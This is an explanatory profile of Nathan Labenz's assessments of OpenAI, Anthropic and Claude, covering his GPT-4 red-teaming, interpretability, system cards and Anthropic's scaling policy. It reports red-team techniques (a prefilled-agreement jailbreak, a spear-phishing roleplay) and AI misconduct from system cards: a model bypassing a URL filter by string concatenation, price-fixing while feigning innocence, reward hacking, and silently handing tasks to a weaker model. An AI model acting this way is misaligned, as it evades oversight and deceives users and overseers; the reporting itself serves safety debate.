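# Nathan Labenz on Anthropic, Claude and the strategy of a safety-focused AI lab

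## Who is Nathan Labenz, and what standards does he apply to AI labs?

Nathan Labenz is an American entrepreneur and the host of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about artificial intelligence that he began in 2023 with Erik Torenberg as co-host. In 2022 he was one of a small group of outsiders who tested GPT-4 for its maker, OpenAI, months before the public saw it. He has since commented often on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable at a given time. One of them is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and describes itself as focused on safety. Labenz had already formed his standards when he began assessing Anthropic, mostly by watching OpenAI closely.

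He told most of that story to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, in an interview recorded on 27 November 2023. Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard, left the field because discoveries came slowly, and founded several technology products before settling on Waymark, a company whose software makes video advertisements for small businesses. He had followed the argument about dangerous AI since the late 2000s, when he read Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essays, and he thought the danger, like an asteroid strike, was unlikely but that someone should be watching for it. For a decade he also tried to put AI into his own products, but nothing worked well enough to ship until late 2021, when a customised version of OpenAI's GPT-3 began to write usable first drafts of video scripts.

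Labenz then dropped nearly everything else. He cancelled Waymark's board meetings and invited the directors to an introductory AI course he was teaching the staff, which one director attended. In 2022 he handed the chief executive job to a longtime colleague so that he could work on AI full time. He calls the role he made for himself "AI scout", someone who tries to follow the whole field and keep a coherent picture of it. By late 2023 he thought no individual could do this any more, and he saw that as a reason for more people to try.

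### The GPT-4 red team

Waymark was a small OpenAI customer known for giving useful feedback, and in late August 2022 OpenAI gave it early access to an unnamed new model. Labenz tested it for two months. In The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, recorded two weeks after GPT-4's launch in March 2023, he explained his method. He re-enacted real consultations he had had with a doctor, a dentist and an immigration lawyer, so that he could check the model's answers against what the professionals had told him. In the dentist case, he described an odd blob of material on the back of a tooth. The model recommended roughly the treatment he had received and mentioned that dentists harden such material with ultraviolet light, a detail he had forgotten and had not typed in. He came to describe GPT-4 as "human-level but not human-like".

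He also wanted to know whether GPT-4 could escape control. With its help, he wrote a program that let it split a goal into parts and delegate them to new copies of itself. GPT-4 used this setup readily but failed on small things. Queen Elizabeth II had just died, so he asked whether she was still alive. The program searched the web, didn't find one exact phrase in a page's headline, and concluded that she was alive. A checking step he had added approved the answer. From this, he judged the model too weak to be a serious danger by itself, and he thought OpenAI should eventually release it.

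The model's behavior alarmed him. OpenAI had trained this version by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model toward answers they will rate highly. The ratings rewarded only helpfulness, so the model learned to satisfy any request. It would discuss how to kill as many people as possible. When Labenz played an agitated opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, the conversation reached targeted assassination within a few rounds, and the model suggested names with reasons for each.

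By then he had joined OpenAI's red team, the people a developer asks to find a model's dangerous or faulty behaviour before release. He thought the effort was weak. Few members were active or knew how to get good results from a language model, and for a time he wrote about half of the group's posts. OpenAI then supplied a "Safety" version that was meant to refuse harmful requests. It refused the question about mass killing when he asked it on its own, but answered if he began the model's reply for it with a few words of cheerful agreement. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce this, although he had many screenshots.

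Labenz asked whether OpenAI had set conditions for release and whether it had a plan for the next, stronger model. The staff said there were plans but they could not discuss them. Labenz told them he felt obliged to take his concern to someone else. He consulted a few well-placed friends, who advised him to speak to a member of OpenAI's board and not to go outside the company. The nonprofit board had the power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The director he met had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. As Labenz remembers it, the director said, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." Labenz urged the director to try the model and to look into the gap between its power and the company's control of it.

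Soon afterwards the red team's organisers called him to an online meeting and ended his participation because he had been talking to people. Another tester had reported him. The director then wrote that Labenz had been "guilty of indiscretions" and that the matter would stay internal from then on.

This account comes from Labenz alone, everyone else in it is anonymous, and he acknowledged that his memory of the director's words might have shifted with retelling. In the March 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he had left out the director and his own removal, and said only that the programme "wound down". He made the rest public on 22 November 2023, days after the board dismissed Altman and then failed to keep him out. He told 80,000 Hours that the story would have come across as an attack on OpenAI before then.

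Later reporting fits Labenz's picture of a badly informed board but doesn't confirm the meeting. Fortune (2024) reported that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted Altman out, accused him of repeated dishonesty and said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes directors who came to distrust him. None of this shows that Labenz's complaint caused the dismissal, and he never said it did. He answered the title question of *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* with "I don't think so".

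### Two halves of a verdict on OpenAI

By the time Labenz told the story of being removed from the safety project, he had spent a year revising his opinion of OpenAI upward. His opinion first improved with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI built it on the weaker GPT-3.5 and held GPT-4 back, which he read as a way to try out safety measures where less could go wrong. On launch day he ran his old red-team prompts through ChatGPT. People found plenty of ways around its refusals, but doing so now took effort.

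Altman later said publicly that the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control systems smarter than people, helped set up a forum where developers could agree on safety practices, and signed White House commitments to outside testing. It also asked for regulation of the largest training runs but not of small developers, a position that Labenz, a self-described lifelong libertarian, found sensible. He gave Altman particular credit for refusing to argue that America must race because China will. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that Altman could easily have used that argument as cover but had spoken against it.

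Some of this credit was for promises. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team that was to get a fifth of its computing power, less than a year after announcing it. Labenz had said only that OpenAI's efforts were "not negligent", which did not mean they would be adequate.

He also had complaints. In one red-team prompt, he told the model that it was a criminal running a spear-phishing attack, a scam aimed at one victim, and that it must extract the target's mother's maiden name or risk jail. He reported the problem to OpenAI through the proper channel, then ran the same prompt after each update to GPT-4 and sent the same email each time the model complied. Only the November 2023 version refused, and it still complied if he described the task in neutral words.

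His larger objection was to the company's purpose. OpenAI had recently made "AGI focus" the first of its core values and declared anything that did not serve it out of scope. It defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI able to do most economically valuable work better than humans. Labenz thought this goal had become an assumption that nobody inside the company would question. He believed GPT-4 was perhaps one to three breakthroughs short of AGI, and that capabilities were advancing much faster than the means of controlling them. He thought pressing on regardless was ideological. When asked what OpenAI should change, he put re-examining that goal first.

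### What he asks of a lab

Labenz's standards have to be inferred from what he praised and what bothered him, because he did not list them. He wants labs to be candid about what their models can do. In his view, a director who has not used the company's main product cannot govern it, and testers who are told nothing about the plan will assume the worst. He also wants labs to be candid about what they cannot foresee. Altman had admitted that he could not say what GPT-5 would do that GPT-4 could not, and Labenz wanted OpenAI to publish how accurate its earlier predictions had been. He was also unhappy that OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4 that November without a thorough comparison to the old one.

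He also asks whether developers' control over their models is improving as fast as the models' capabilities. Because he was comparing two trends, he could think GPT-4 safe to release and still be worried by it. The spear-phishing prompt mattered to him less for the harm it could do than as a sign of whether developers can make a model do as they intend. He saw little reason to trust them with a powerful system if they couldn't do this with a weak one.

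He also wants people inside the lab who will question its goal. The failed dismissal of Altman, in which OpenAI's board gave way after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, persuaded him that boards could not restrain a lab and that employees were now the last check. He estimated that 5% of OpenAI's staff, about 35 people, would be enough to force the world to pay attention if they were ready to resign over a danger.

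One weakness in his approach is how much weight he gives to what lab leaders say. He had some reason to do so. Between his testing of GPT-4 and its release, he compared Altman's cryptic public remarks with what he knew of the model and found them accurate. But claims about an existing product are easier to check than promises of future restraint.

Labenz calls himself an "adoption accelerationist and a hyperscaling pauser". He wants everyone to have existing AI systems quickly and the jump to much larger ones delayed, so his demands do not come from a dislike of AI. Before telling the red-team story, he read out a study of Waymo's driverless cars, which had caused no bodily injury claims in 3.8 million miles, where human drivers would have caused about four. He wanted people without a doctor to have GPT-4's medical advice immediately. In the second half of the interview, which 80,000 Hours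 released in early 2024, he said that a self-driving car "can only do one thing" and will not unexpectedly become able to do science. He contrasted this with a system better than people at everything. He preferred a collection of specialist AI systems, each superhuman in its own field but with large gaps in its abilities, and wanted at least a couple of years' thought before anything more general.

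Labenz himself had given a reason to doubt that anyone could hold to that. He had come to think advanced AI more or less inevitable, because computing power and data were piling up anyway and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that somebody would have found it or something like it. Wiblin pointed out that in that case narrow systems only delay the arrival of advanced AI, and Labenz did not really dispute it.

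### Anthropic, as he saw it in 2023

Anthropic starts from much the same belief. A group of former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded it in 2021. The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. A lab at the frontier can study the most capable models directly and have a say in the rules that governments and competitors settle on. But it also becomes another competitor in the race it worries about.

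In 2023 Labenz's remarks about Anthropic were brief and mostly kind. He paid most attention to OpenAI, which supplied Waymark's main models, and he considered GPT-4 the best public model by a clear margin. In August he wrote to Wiblin that it was "hard for me to imagine a much better game board", because the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all took the risks seriously, including extinction. He singled out Anthropic in one area, telling 80,000 Hours that it was "probably the leader in thoughtful policy engagement", though OpenAI had done a lot as well.

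Labenz said that Claude 2 was very good with long documents. He had recommended it to a Canadian historian working through archives, who could not get it because Anthropic had not yet reached an agreement with Canada's regulator. Labenz cited this as an example of dumb regulation. He also named Claude, ChatGPT and Perplexity among the tools that newcomers should try. He was much less enthusiastic about Claude then than in later years. He did not mention the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published commitment to match safety measures to its models' capabilities, though the company had issued it that September.

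His one real doubt was about secrecy inside Anthropic. At OpenAI, as he understood it, most employees knew roughly what their colleagues were building. Anthropic restricted its most sensitive technical knowledge to those who needed it, so that a spy on the staff could not take everything. He thought the company regarded such spies as inevitable, and he considered the aim worthwhile. But if employees are the last check on a lab, they have to know what it is making, and the restriction might leave too few of them able to ask whether they should be making it. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that this thought was new to him, and that he did not know enough about Anthropic's arrangements to say whether they were a problem.

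## What does he praise in Claude and in Anthropic's safety research?

In 2023 Labenz valued Claude mainly for reading long documents, but by November 2024 he was also writing software with it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi’s POV*, he described building a small app that helps people write good examples for an AI system to imitate. He would paste the app's entire code into both Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he called "amazing", and an early version of OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and ask them the same question. For small changes, he found Sonnet as good or slightly more precise. It also worked properly inside Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, where o1 tended to break the required format.

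Labenz preferred o1 for bigger questions, such as how to add a feature. Sonnet gave one answer, often the best one, while o1 would sometimes describe a quick hack, a heavy rebuild and something in between, then recommend one for his project. His podcast guest Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, replied that Sonnet would list options too if asked. Labenz conceded that giving both models the same prompt might not be a fair test.

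By March 2026, when the newest Claude was Opus 4.6, Labenz had spent four months giving his son's medical test results and bedside updates to the latest Claude, GPT and Gemini models and asking each what he might be missing. In *Zvi's Mic Works!*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, he called the three "broadly very comparable" and said he would be only a little worse off with only one of them. Mowshowitz thought much less of Gemini. The two agreed that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still in contention, with Anthropic probably slightly ahead of OpenAI.

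Labenz was also a heavy user of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. He would start a session with about six windows still open from the last one and work up to a dozen. He expected this way of working to be short-lived, because faster models would answer before he could switch windows. In May 2026, The Cognitive Revolution described a Claude Code instance that he had given a one-gigabyte database of five years of his digital history.

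Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while Labenz was co-hosting a live morning show with Prakash Narayanan. Fable impressed him more than any earlier Claude. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), he said he had listened to a guest's forthcoming book without taking notes, so he gave Fable the text and his old interview outlines and asked it to draft questions. He used to take a detail or two from such drafts and discard the rest. This time he felt good about using the draft itself, especially its choice of quotations, though he said he still had to prepare mentally.

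He also pointed to a test by Thoughtful, a start-up co-founded by Karina Nguyen, who used to work at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the test, a large model has to train a small one to solve a puzzle a little like sudoku. Earlier models had barely managed it, but Fable improved the small models' results more than tenfold. Labenz liked this because it could lead to the cheap, narrow specialists he had wanted in 2023. He presented it as evidence about recursive self-improvement too, since a model that can train other models is doing part of an AI lab's work.

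### The Twitter trial

Labenz gave Fable control of his Twitter account on the Wednesday of its launch week. It promoted that day's show, scheduling its own posts and finding people to tag without asking for his approval. He also told it to find people who had made interesting things and invite them onto the next morning's show. He expected it to make at least one mistake, and said he usually makes one himself over a handful of tweets.

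Fable began each invitation by saying that it was the one writing and that Labenz had asked it to book the show. Labenz had told it to disclose this, and said he would otherwise have "felt too guilty" sending messages in his own name. He judged the work "very solid", comparable to that of a competent professional, and two days in he said it had not embarrassed him.

Few people replied. Labenz thought the opening line was a large part of the reason, because strangers would assume a message from an AI was spam. Some people who knew him found it funny but couldn't come. Shlok Khemani, who had used Fable to build a 3D model of Yosemite, accepted, but told Labenz he would not have answered if the message had hidden that an AI wrote it. In his view, people resent AI work when it is passed off as a person's.

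The trial doesn't show which of them is right. Labenz sent no undisclosed invitations for comparison, and a stranger asking for a live appearance the next morning would get few replies anyway. Khemani was one of the few who answered, so his reaction may not be typical. The claim in the episode's introduction that Fable "booked Thursday's show by itself" is generous, since Labenz himself described getting "a couple" of responses.

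Labenz had a personal reason for the experiment, which he called "exposure therapy". He had always typed every word himself so that nobody would suspect him of passing off AI writing as his own, and he had begun to think this was holding him back. He did not plan to give up the account permanently. The trial is better evidence that he had come to trust Claude than of how well Claude does the job.

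He was less happy that, at launch, Fable declined some tasks or handed them to a weaker model without telling the user. Customers objected loudly and Anthropic reversed the policy. The company had reasoned that people can probe a visible limit until they find a way around it, while a hidden one can be narrower and still deter Chinese companies from using Fable to catch up. Labenz found this reasoning "pretty compelling", but thought Anthropic had failed to see how unfriendly the policy would look from outside. His response was mild, given that he had criticised OpenAI in 2023 for updating GPT-4 without thoroughly comparing it with the old version, a lesser problem for customers than not knowing which model has answered.

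### Anthropic as a sponsor

Anthropic also advertises on the podcast. *The Cognitive Revolution* lists Claude among the sponsors of an episode from 8 October 2025, and the arrangement may have started earlier. Its December 2025 episodes list Google's AI Studio several times but not Claude. Claude returned as a sponsor in 2026.

Labenz discloses the sponsorship in the usual way for a podcast. The show notes name Claude as a sponsor, and a labelled break includes a short advertisement with a link. In the Fable launch episode, that break comes six seconds into the segment on the Twitter trial. The podcast's *Sponsors* page does not list Claude, but it has offers from 2025 and may be out of date.

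In a November 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Labenz thanked his sponsors and said they "have never attempted to influence our editorial direction". That episode's sponsors were Notion, Oracle, SelectQuote and 80,000 Hours. He said this almost a year before the October 2025 episode, so it isn't evidence about his dealings with Anthropic. Some AI publications have a stricter rule. The newsletter Understanding AI says in *Our advertising principles* that it refuses sponsorship from companies it is likely to write about, and it gives Anthropic as an example.

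Some evidence suggests that the advertising has not bought his opinions. He was already calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet amazing in 2024. He made some of his warmest comments on Claude's character in the March 2026 episode, whose listed sponsors were two other companies. The launch episode that Claude sponsored also gave plenty of time to critics of Anthropic's methods. A subtler effect, such as going easier on a sponsor over issues like the hidden refusals, would be hard to detect from outside.

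### Reading the model's internals

Of Anthropic's research, Labenz has most clearly praised its work on interpretability, which tries to work out what a model is computing. He explained it to the journalist Robert Wright in 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Understanding AI "Understanding" with Robert Wright of Nonzero Newsletter & Podcast*. A language model processes text in layers and passes its intermediate results between them as a single list of perhaps 4,000 to 16,000 numbers. It represents far more concepts than that, so it spreads each concept across many numbers, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

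Anthropic untangled these lists with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each list *x* as a sum, *x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …. Each *d* is a fixed pattern of numbers, called a feature, and each *a* is how strongly that feature is present. The network has millions of features, but training penalises it for using more than a few at once, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. Labenz said Anthropic had isolated more than 10 million features.

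One of them represented the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic kept it turned up whatever the user was talking about, and released the result as Golden Gate Claude. Wright recalled that when asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

Labenz valued this because he judges any claim about a model's internals by whether engineers can use it to change what the model does. A feature that activates when the bridge is mentioned might be a coincidence, but if turning it up makes the model talk about the bridge, the feature helps produce that behaviour. He thought the method might eventually give developers the control he had found lacking in GPT-4. He also said much work remained, because many features had no obvious meaning and some might represent things people should watch for.

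By June 2026 Anthropic had a related tool, the natural-language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal state into readable text. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026) describes what the tool revealed about Fable, drawing on Mowshowitz's reading of the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Fable had been told not to access the internet, but the decoded text showed it settling on a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter", assembling a blocked address from pieces so that the filter would not recognise it. This behaviour is worrying, but it is encouraging that the tool revealed it, since none of it appeared in the reasoning that Fable wrote out.

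### What the system cards report

Labenz has said little in praise of system cards themselves. He reads them for bad news, and finds a lot of it in Anthropic's. In the system card for Fable, he picked out examples of written reasoning that had turned into strings of emojis, which Anthropic called an extreme case. This concerned him because so much of the plan for controlling self-improving AI seemed to depend on watching what models do and think. Scalable oversight, which uses AI to help supervise AI, looked to him like more monitoring from different angles. His guest prinz, an anonymous lawyer who runs a legal reasoning benchmark, answered that OpenAI's models had shown the same thing, and added that a superintelligent system that knew it was being watched might choose its thoughts accordingly.

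Mowshowitz was more disturbed by Fable's conduct in Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Fable tried to fix prices with competitors, which Narayanan said the testers had not seen from Opus. Mowshowitz objected most to the pretence, saying Fable knew its conduct was shady and acted as if it wasn't. Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, was calmer, pointing out that the test leaves it unclear whether collusion is against the rules or part of the game, as bluffing is in poker, and that the model has nobody to ask. But Labenz noted that the most ruthless behaviour tends to earn the most money in such simulations. If so, customers who want profitable agents may end up rewarding ruthlessness.

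### The constitution and the "stable basin"

Anthropic shapes Claude's character mainly through a constitution, a written account of the values it wants Claude to have. Claude models use the document to produce training conversations and to rank possible answers, and later models learn from the results. The company published a new version in early 2026 for anyone to use.

In the March 2026 conversation, Mowshowitz complained that Google had made Gemini paranoid and psychologically damaged. Labenz suggested that Google take Anthropic's constitution, replace "Claude" with "Gemini" throughout, and see whether the next model was more coherent. Mowshowitz teased him for wanting to press a "fix everything" button, and thought Google had the means to do something similar but not the culture. Labenz still found the idea "at least somewhat plausible" because Anthropic had published so much of its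 approach.

He reasoned that a model might find what he called a "stable basin", a character that is psychologically healthy and fairly virtuous and that tends to persist. Mowshowitz explained that this would matter when AI systems help train their successors, because a model that only tries to copy its values will copy them imperfectly, and the errors will add up. If each generation adds one unit of error, there will be a hundred units after a hundred generations, but if each generation also corrects a tenth of the error it inherits, the total will never go above ten. So Mowshowitz was more impressed by signs that Claude wants to improve its values than by signs that it resists changes to them. He thought Anthropic's approach had a real chance of working, but no better than an even one.

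Labenz had said online that he was more optimistic about the constitutional approach than he had expected to be, and had taken "a fair amount of heat" for it. Years earlier he had doubted that any AI would understand human values, and now he had one that seemed to understand him. Mowshowitz replied that a model can know what people want and not care. Labenz's tests of GPT-4 in 2022 had shown him that a helpful manner proves little.

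In June 2026 Labenz put the hopeful view to Irving and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who were starting a research organisation called Sequent to look for theoretical guarantees about AI behaviour. He said that Claude had been supervising itself for a few generations and things seemed to be going well. Murfet shared the feeling but thought the evidence was thin, because it came from a tiny share of people's conversations with Claude and from tests on which measured misbehaviour was falling. He also understood that the system card for Mythos, a sister model to Fable, still described reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. "I would like to know that rather than just hope that," Murfet said of the basin. Labenz opened the episode with the line and called it "the week in miniature".

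Irving explained why more good behaviour from Claude might not settle the matter. People can still check most of what today's models do, but a model may behave differently once it is more capable than whatever supervises it. He said nobody yet has a theory of how character training would carry over to that point, but one might not be hard to find, because few people have tried.

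## Does he think a safety-focused lab should race at the frontier?

Anthropic's case for racing starts from a premise Labenz already held in 2023, that advanced AI is more or less inevitable. If so, the company argues, a careful lab does more good at the frontier, through its research and its influence on others. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that working with frontier models was "an essential ingredient" in finding ways to reduce AI's risks. But staying near the frontier takes enormous computing power, and the careful lab has to race because paying for that power takes products that can compete with OpenAI's and Google's.

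Labenz has credited Anthropic with influencing other labs. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*, recorded around May 2024, he said the company had tried to bring a "race to the top" to an intensifying competition. His main example was the Responsible Scaling Policy, which he said had set a new standard that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, goes further and describes such policies as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

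The obvious objection is that another strong competitor makes everyone go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the world is better off with Anthropic in the race, but he told The Cognitive Revolution in March 2026 that models were probably significantly better because Claude Code existed. He wasn't sure OpenAI would have built Codex, its competing coding agent, without Claude Code.

The case for racing also has no natural stopping point, because if a careful lab should match its competitors at one level of capability, the same reasoning applies at the next, where the models are more dangerous. Any lab can also believe that it is the careful one. Nobody knows how OpenAI and Google would have behaved if Anthropic had never existed, so the matter can't be settled.

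### The Claude 3 dispute

For a while, many people thought Anthropic had found a way around the objection. They expected it to match the best models but not release anything better, so that competitors wouldn't feel pushed to cut corners. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with that, as both were weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released the Claude 3 family, saying that it set "new industry benchmarks" and that its largest model, Opus, beat its peers on most of the common tests.

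Critics replied that Anthropic had misled people either way. If Opus led the field, the company had broken an understanding that had won it supporters and staff, and if it didn't, the announcement was wrong. Opus had not moved the frontier much on benchmarks. Anthropic had mostly compared it with the original GPT-4, then a year old, and OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Opus on every benchmark where both had results. Labenz loved Opus for its writing, but he thought GPT-4 was slightly better at some technical tasks and that the leading labs were "neck and neck".

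The harder question was what Anthropic had let people believe about its plans. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, reportedly got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that the company would not meaningfully advance the frontier. But in a leaked pitch to investors, Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Some critics concluded that Amodei had deceived somebody. Defenders pointed out that a lab could train the best models for its own research and sell only the second best, in which case both stories could be true. One Anthropic employee also said that, before joining, he had never understood the company to have a rule against advancing the frontier.

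Labenz asked Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, about this on The Cognitive Revolution about two months after the release. Labenz said he had heard many times that Anthropic's strategy was to avoid advancing the state of the art, though never from anyone who worked there. Albert replied that "we've never claimed nor said that at all". He added that the company had made no public statement about how capable its releases would be, and referred Labenz to an essay on its website about its views on AI safety.

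The answer was narrow, because the critics were mostly complaining about private assurances and hints. Labenz didn't press him. Labenz said he had read the essay and mainly remembered how uncertain Anthropic was about how hard it would be to make AI safe. He then suggested that the research seemed to be going at least as well as anyone had hoped. He had opened the episode by saying he deeply respected the company, and nothing in the exchange suggests he felt misled.

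Mowshowitz returned to the dispute in the March 2026 episode. As far as he knew, nobody had found a flat promise from someone with the authority to make one. But he said many people at Anthropic had heavily implied one, and that the company had used that impression in recruiting and probably in some of its fundraising.

### The promise of 2023 and the rewrite of 2026

Anthropic (2023) called the first edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment to a concrete framework", but said the framework would evolve. The policy focused on catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation directly caused by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

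As GovAI explains, Anthropic's framework defined levels of capability and the protections each would need to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next set of protections in place in time. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, called this commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still summarised the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

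Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if only one paused, things could get worse. In that case "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

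The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely for AI that can automate research, including AI research. The policy's threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. At that point, the recommendations say a developer should be able to argue strongly that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model, and that the company's own chief executive couldn't cause one by misusing it. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work and have AI check them, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and publish the results with outside review. These measures are useful, but planning to improve security is a much weaker commitment than promising to be secure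 before continuing.

Anthropic also took on a duty to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining whether its models' benefits justify their dangers. It must also keep a public list of safety goals and report whether it has met them, although it says the goals are "not hard commitments".

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead on a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

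That leaves out the most likely case, a careless competitor close behind, which is also where the old promise would have hurt Anthropic most. Labenz and Mowshowitz thought in March 2026 that Anthropic was only slightly ahead of OpenAI, if at all, and the first promise requires a bigger lead. The second promise requires good evidence about every serious competitor, so one careless lab would release Anthropic from it.

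In April, Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. It always had that freedom, and the 2023 policy mattered because it set out the conditions under which the company would have to pause.

One defence is that Anthropic had never bound itself as tightly as people thought. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

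### Labenz's response

Labenz had got roughly that impression. In the March 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution, before raising the new policy, he talked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. He thought Anthropic had focused on it the most and for the longest. He said that in every conversation he had with its staff in 2025, they already gave the sense that "this is kind of starting to happen".

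Nobody at Anthropic had told Labenz that the models were coming up with the best new research ideas, and he wasn't sure anyone would say so even in 2026. But the models were doing something more basic, criticising and filtering their own outputs, and this seemed to be improving the results. Staff were also getting much more done. He had heard about a growth marketing department of one person, and about a lawyer with no coding experience who had used Claude to build a system for reviewing everything the company wanted to publish. Neither example is AI research, so they are better evidence of a productive company than of a model improving itself. Still, everything he heard suggested that Anthropic's staff believed self-improving models were coming soon.

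Labenz took it seriously himself. At the start of the episode he guessed that future historians would see early 2026 as the time when the world began to enter such a process, perhaps with no way back. He felt as if things had skipped the middle, going from the end of the beginning to "the beginning of the end". Mowshowitz thought this was the start of the middle, and that the endgame would come when human research talent no longer mattered.

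Labenz thought the timing was bad, because Anthropic had loosened its promise just as its staff expected the most dangerous kind of progress to begin. He had understood the old policy to mean that the company would not go past the point where it could proceed safely. Now, as he summarised it, Anthropic had more or less said that it couldn't opt out of the race alone, because the world would be worse off if it did. He noted that people were now paying a lot of attention to the clause that let the company change its mind. He also credited Anthropic with changing the policy "very explicitly".

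Labenz then remarked that, as far as he had seen, nobody had resigned in protest after Anthropic weakened its central safety promise. He called this "striking" and asked Mowshowitz whether it had surprised him. In 2023 Labenz had described employees as the last check on a lab. Anthropic's staff seemed proud to work there, mostly because the company had just refused demands from the Pentagon. They may have agreed with the change to the safety promise, or their pride in the refusal may have made the change easier to accept.

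Labenz took Anthropic's staff to be thinking that they were the good guys and that "the race is better off with us in it". He said he was "always very skeptical of this", but didn't explain why or say that Anthropic was wrong. He asked Mowshowitz whether he accepted the argument, and whether it would have been better for the company to announce that it had a model it could not release.

### Mowshowitz's answer, and a harsher one

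Mowshowitz had not yet read the new policy in detail, but he had read the published criticisms and Anthropic's explanation. He agreed that the company deserved credit for speaking up early. If you have told a friend you would lend them money but realise you won't, you should say so before they need it.

But Anthropic had still broken a promise, he said, and nothing unexpected had happened to justify it. Competitors had raced, as everyone had predicted they would. People had made decisions based on the policy, and Mowshowitz himself had taken it into account when friends asked whether they should work at Anthropic.

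He also thought the company had fallen short of its old procedures before it changed them. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, its tests could no longer show that the models were safely below the next danger level, so it relied on judgement, or "vibes" as he put it. He agreed with releasing both models but worried about what would happen when a decision was close. Anthropic had admitted part of this two weeks before the rewrite, when it said ruling out dangerous research ability in its models required assessments "more subjective than we would like". He thought Anthropic's real policy was now to ask people to trust its judgement.

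And yet Labenz thought the world was much better with Anthropic competing. He had once believed the opposite, that the company intensified the race without being much more responsible than its competitors. He changed his mind because of its alignment research, its willingness to stand up for its principles, and its approach to Claude's character, which he thought was the only approach among the leading labs that might work.

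Some of Mowshowitz's friends think that founding Anthropic was a mistake, that the company is doing harm, and that its employees should quit. Mowshowitz called this view reasonable, though he didn't share it. It takes the objection to racing to its conclusion, and he accepted part of the case for it, agreeing that Anthropic had sped up the field and gone back on its word. He and his friends differ mainly on how much Anthropic's safety research is worth, which depends on whether it will still work on much stronger models.

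### Slowing down together

Labenz had wanted the frontier to slow down since 2023, when he called himself a "hyperscaling pauser". In April 2025, introducing The Cognitive Revolution's *Is o3 AGI?*, he said he was inclined to support efforts to automate mundane work rather than push models to ever higher general intelligence. He also asked there whether OpenAI was "ideologically committed" to being first into an explosion of self-improving AI, but said Anthropic was doing great work "in just about every respect". A year later he described Anthropic as the lab most focused on recursive self-improvement, without using the word "ideological". He seems to have given Anthropic more benefit of the doubt than OpenAI for much the same ambition.

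In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei signed too. Not all the signatories wanted a standstill. One of them, Dean Ball of OpenAI, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate".

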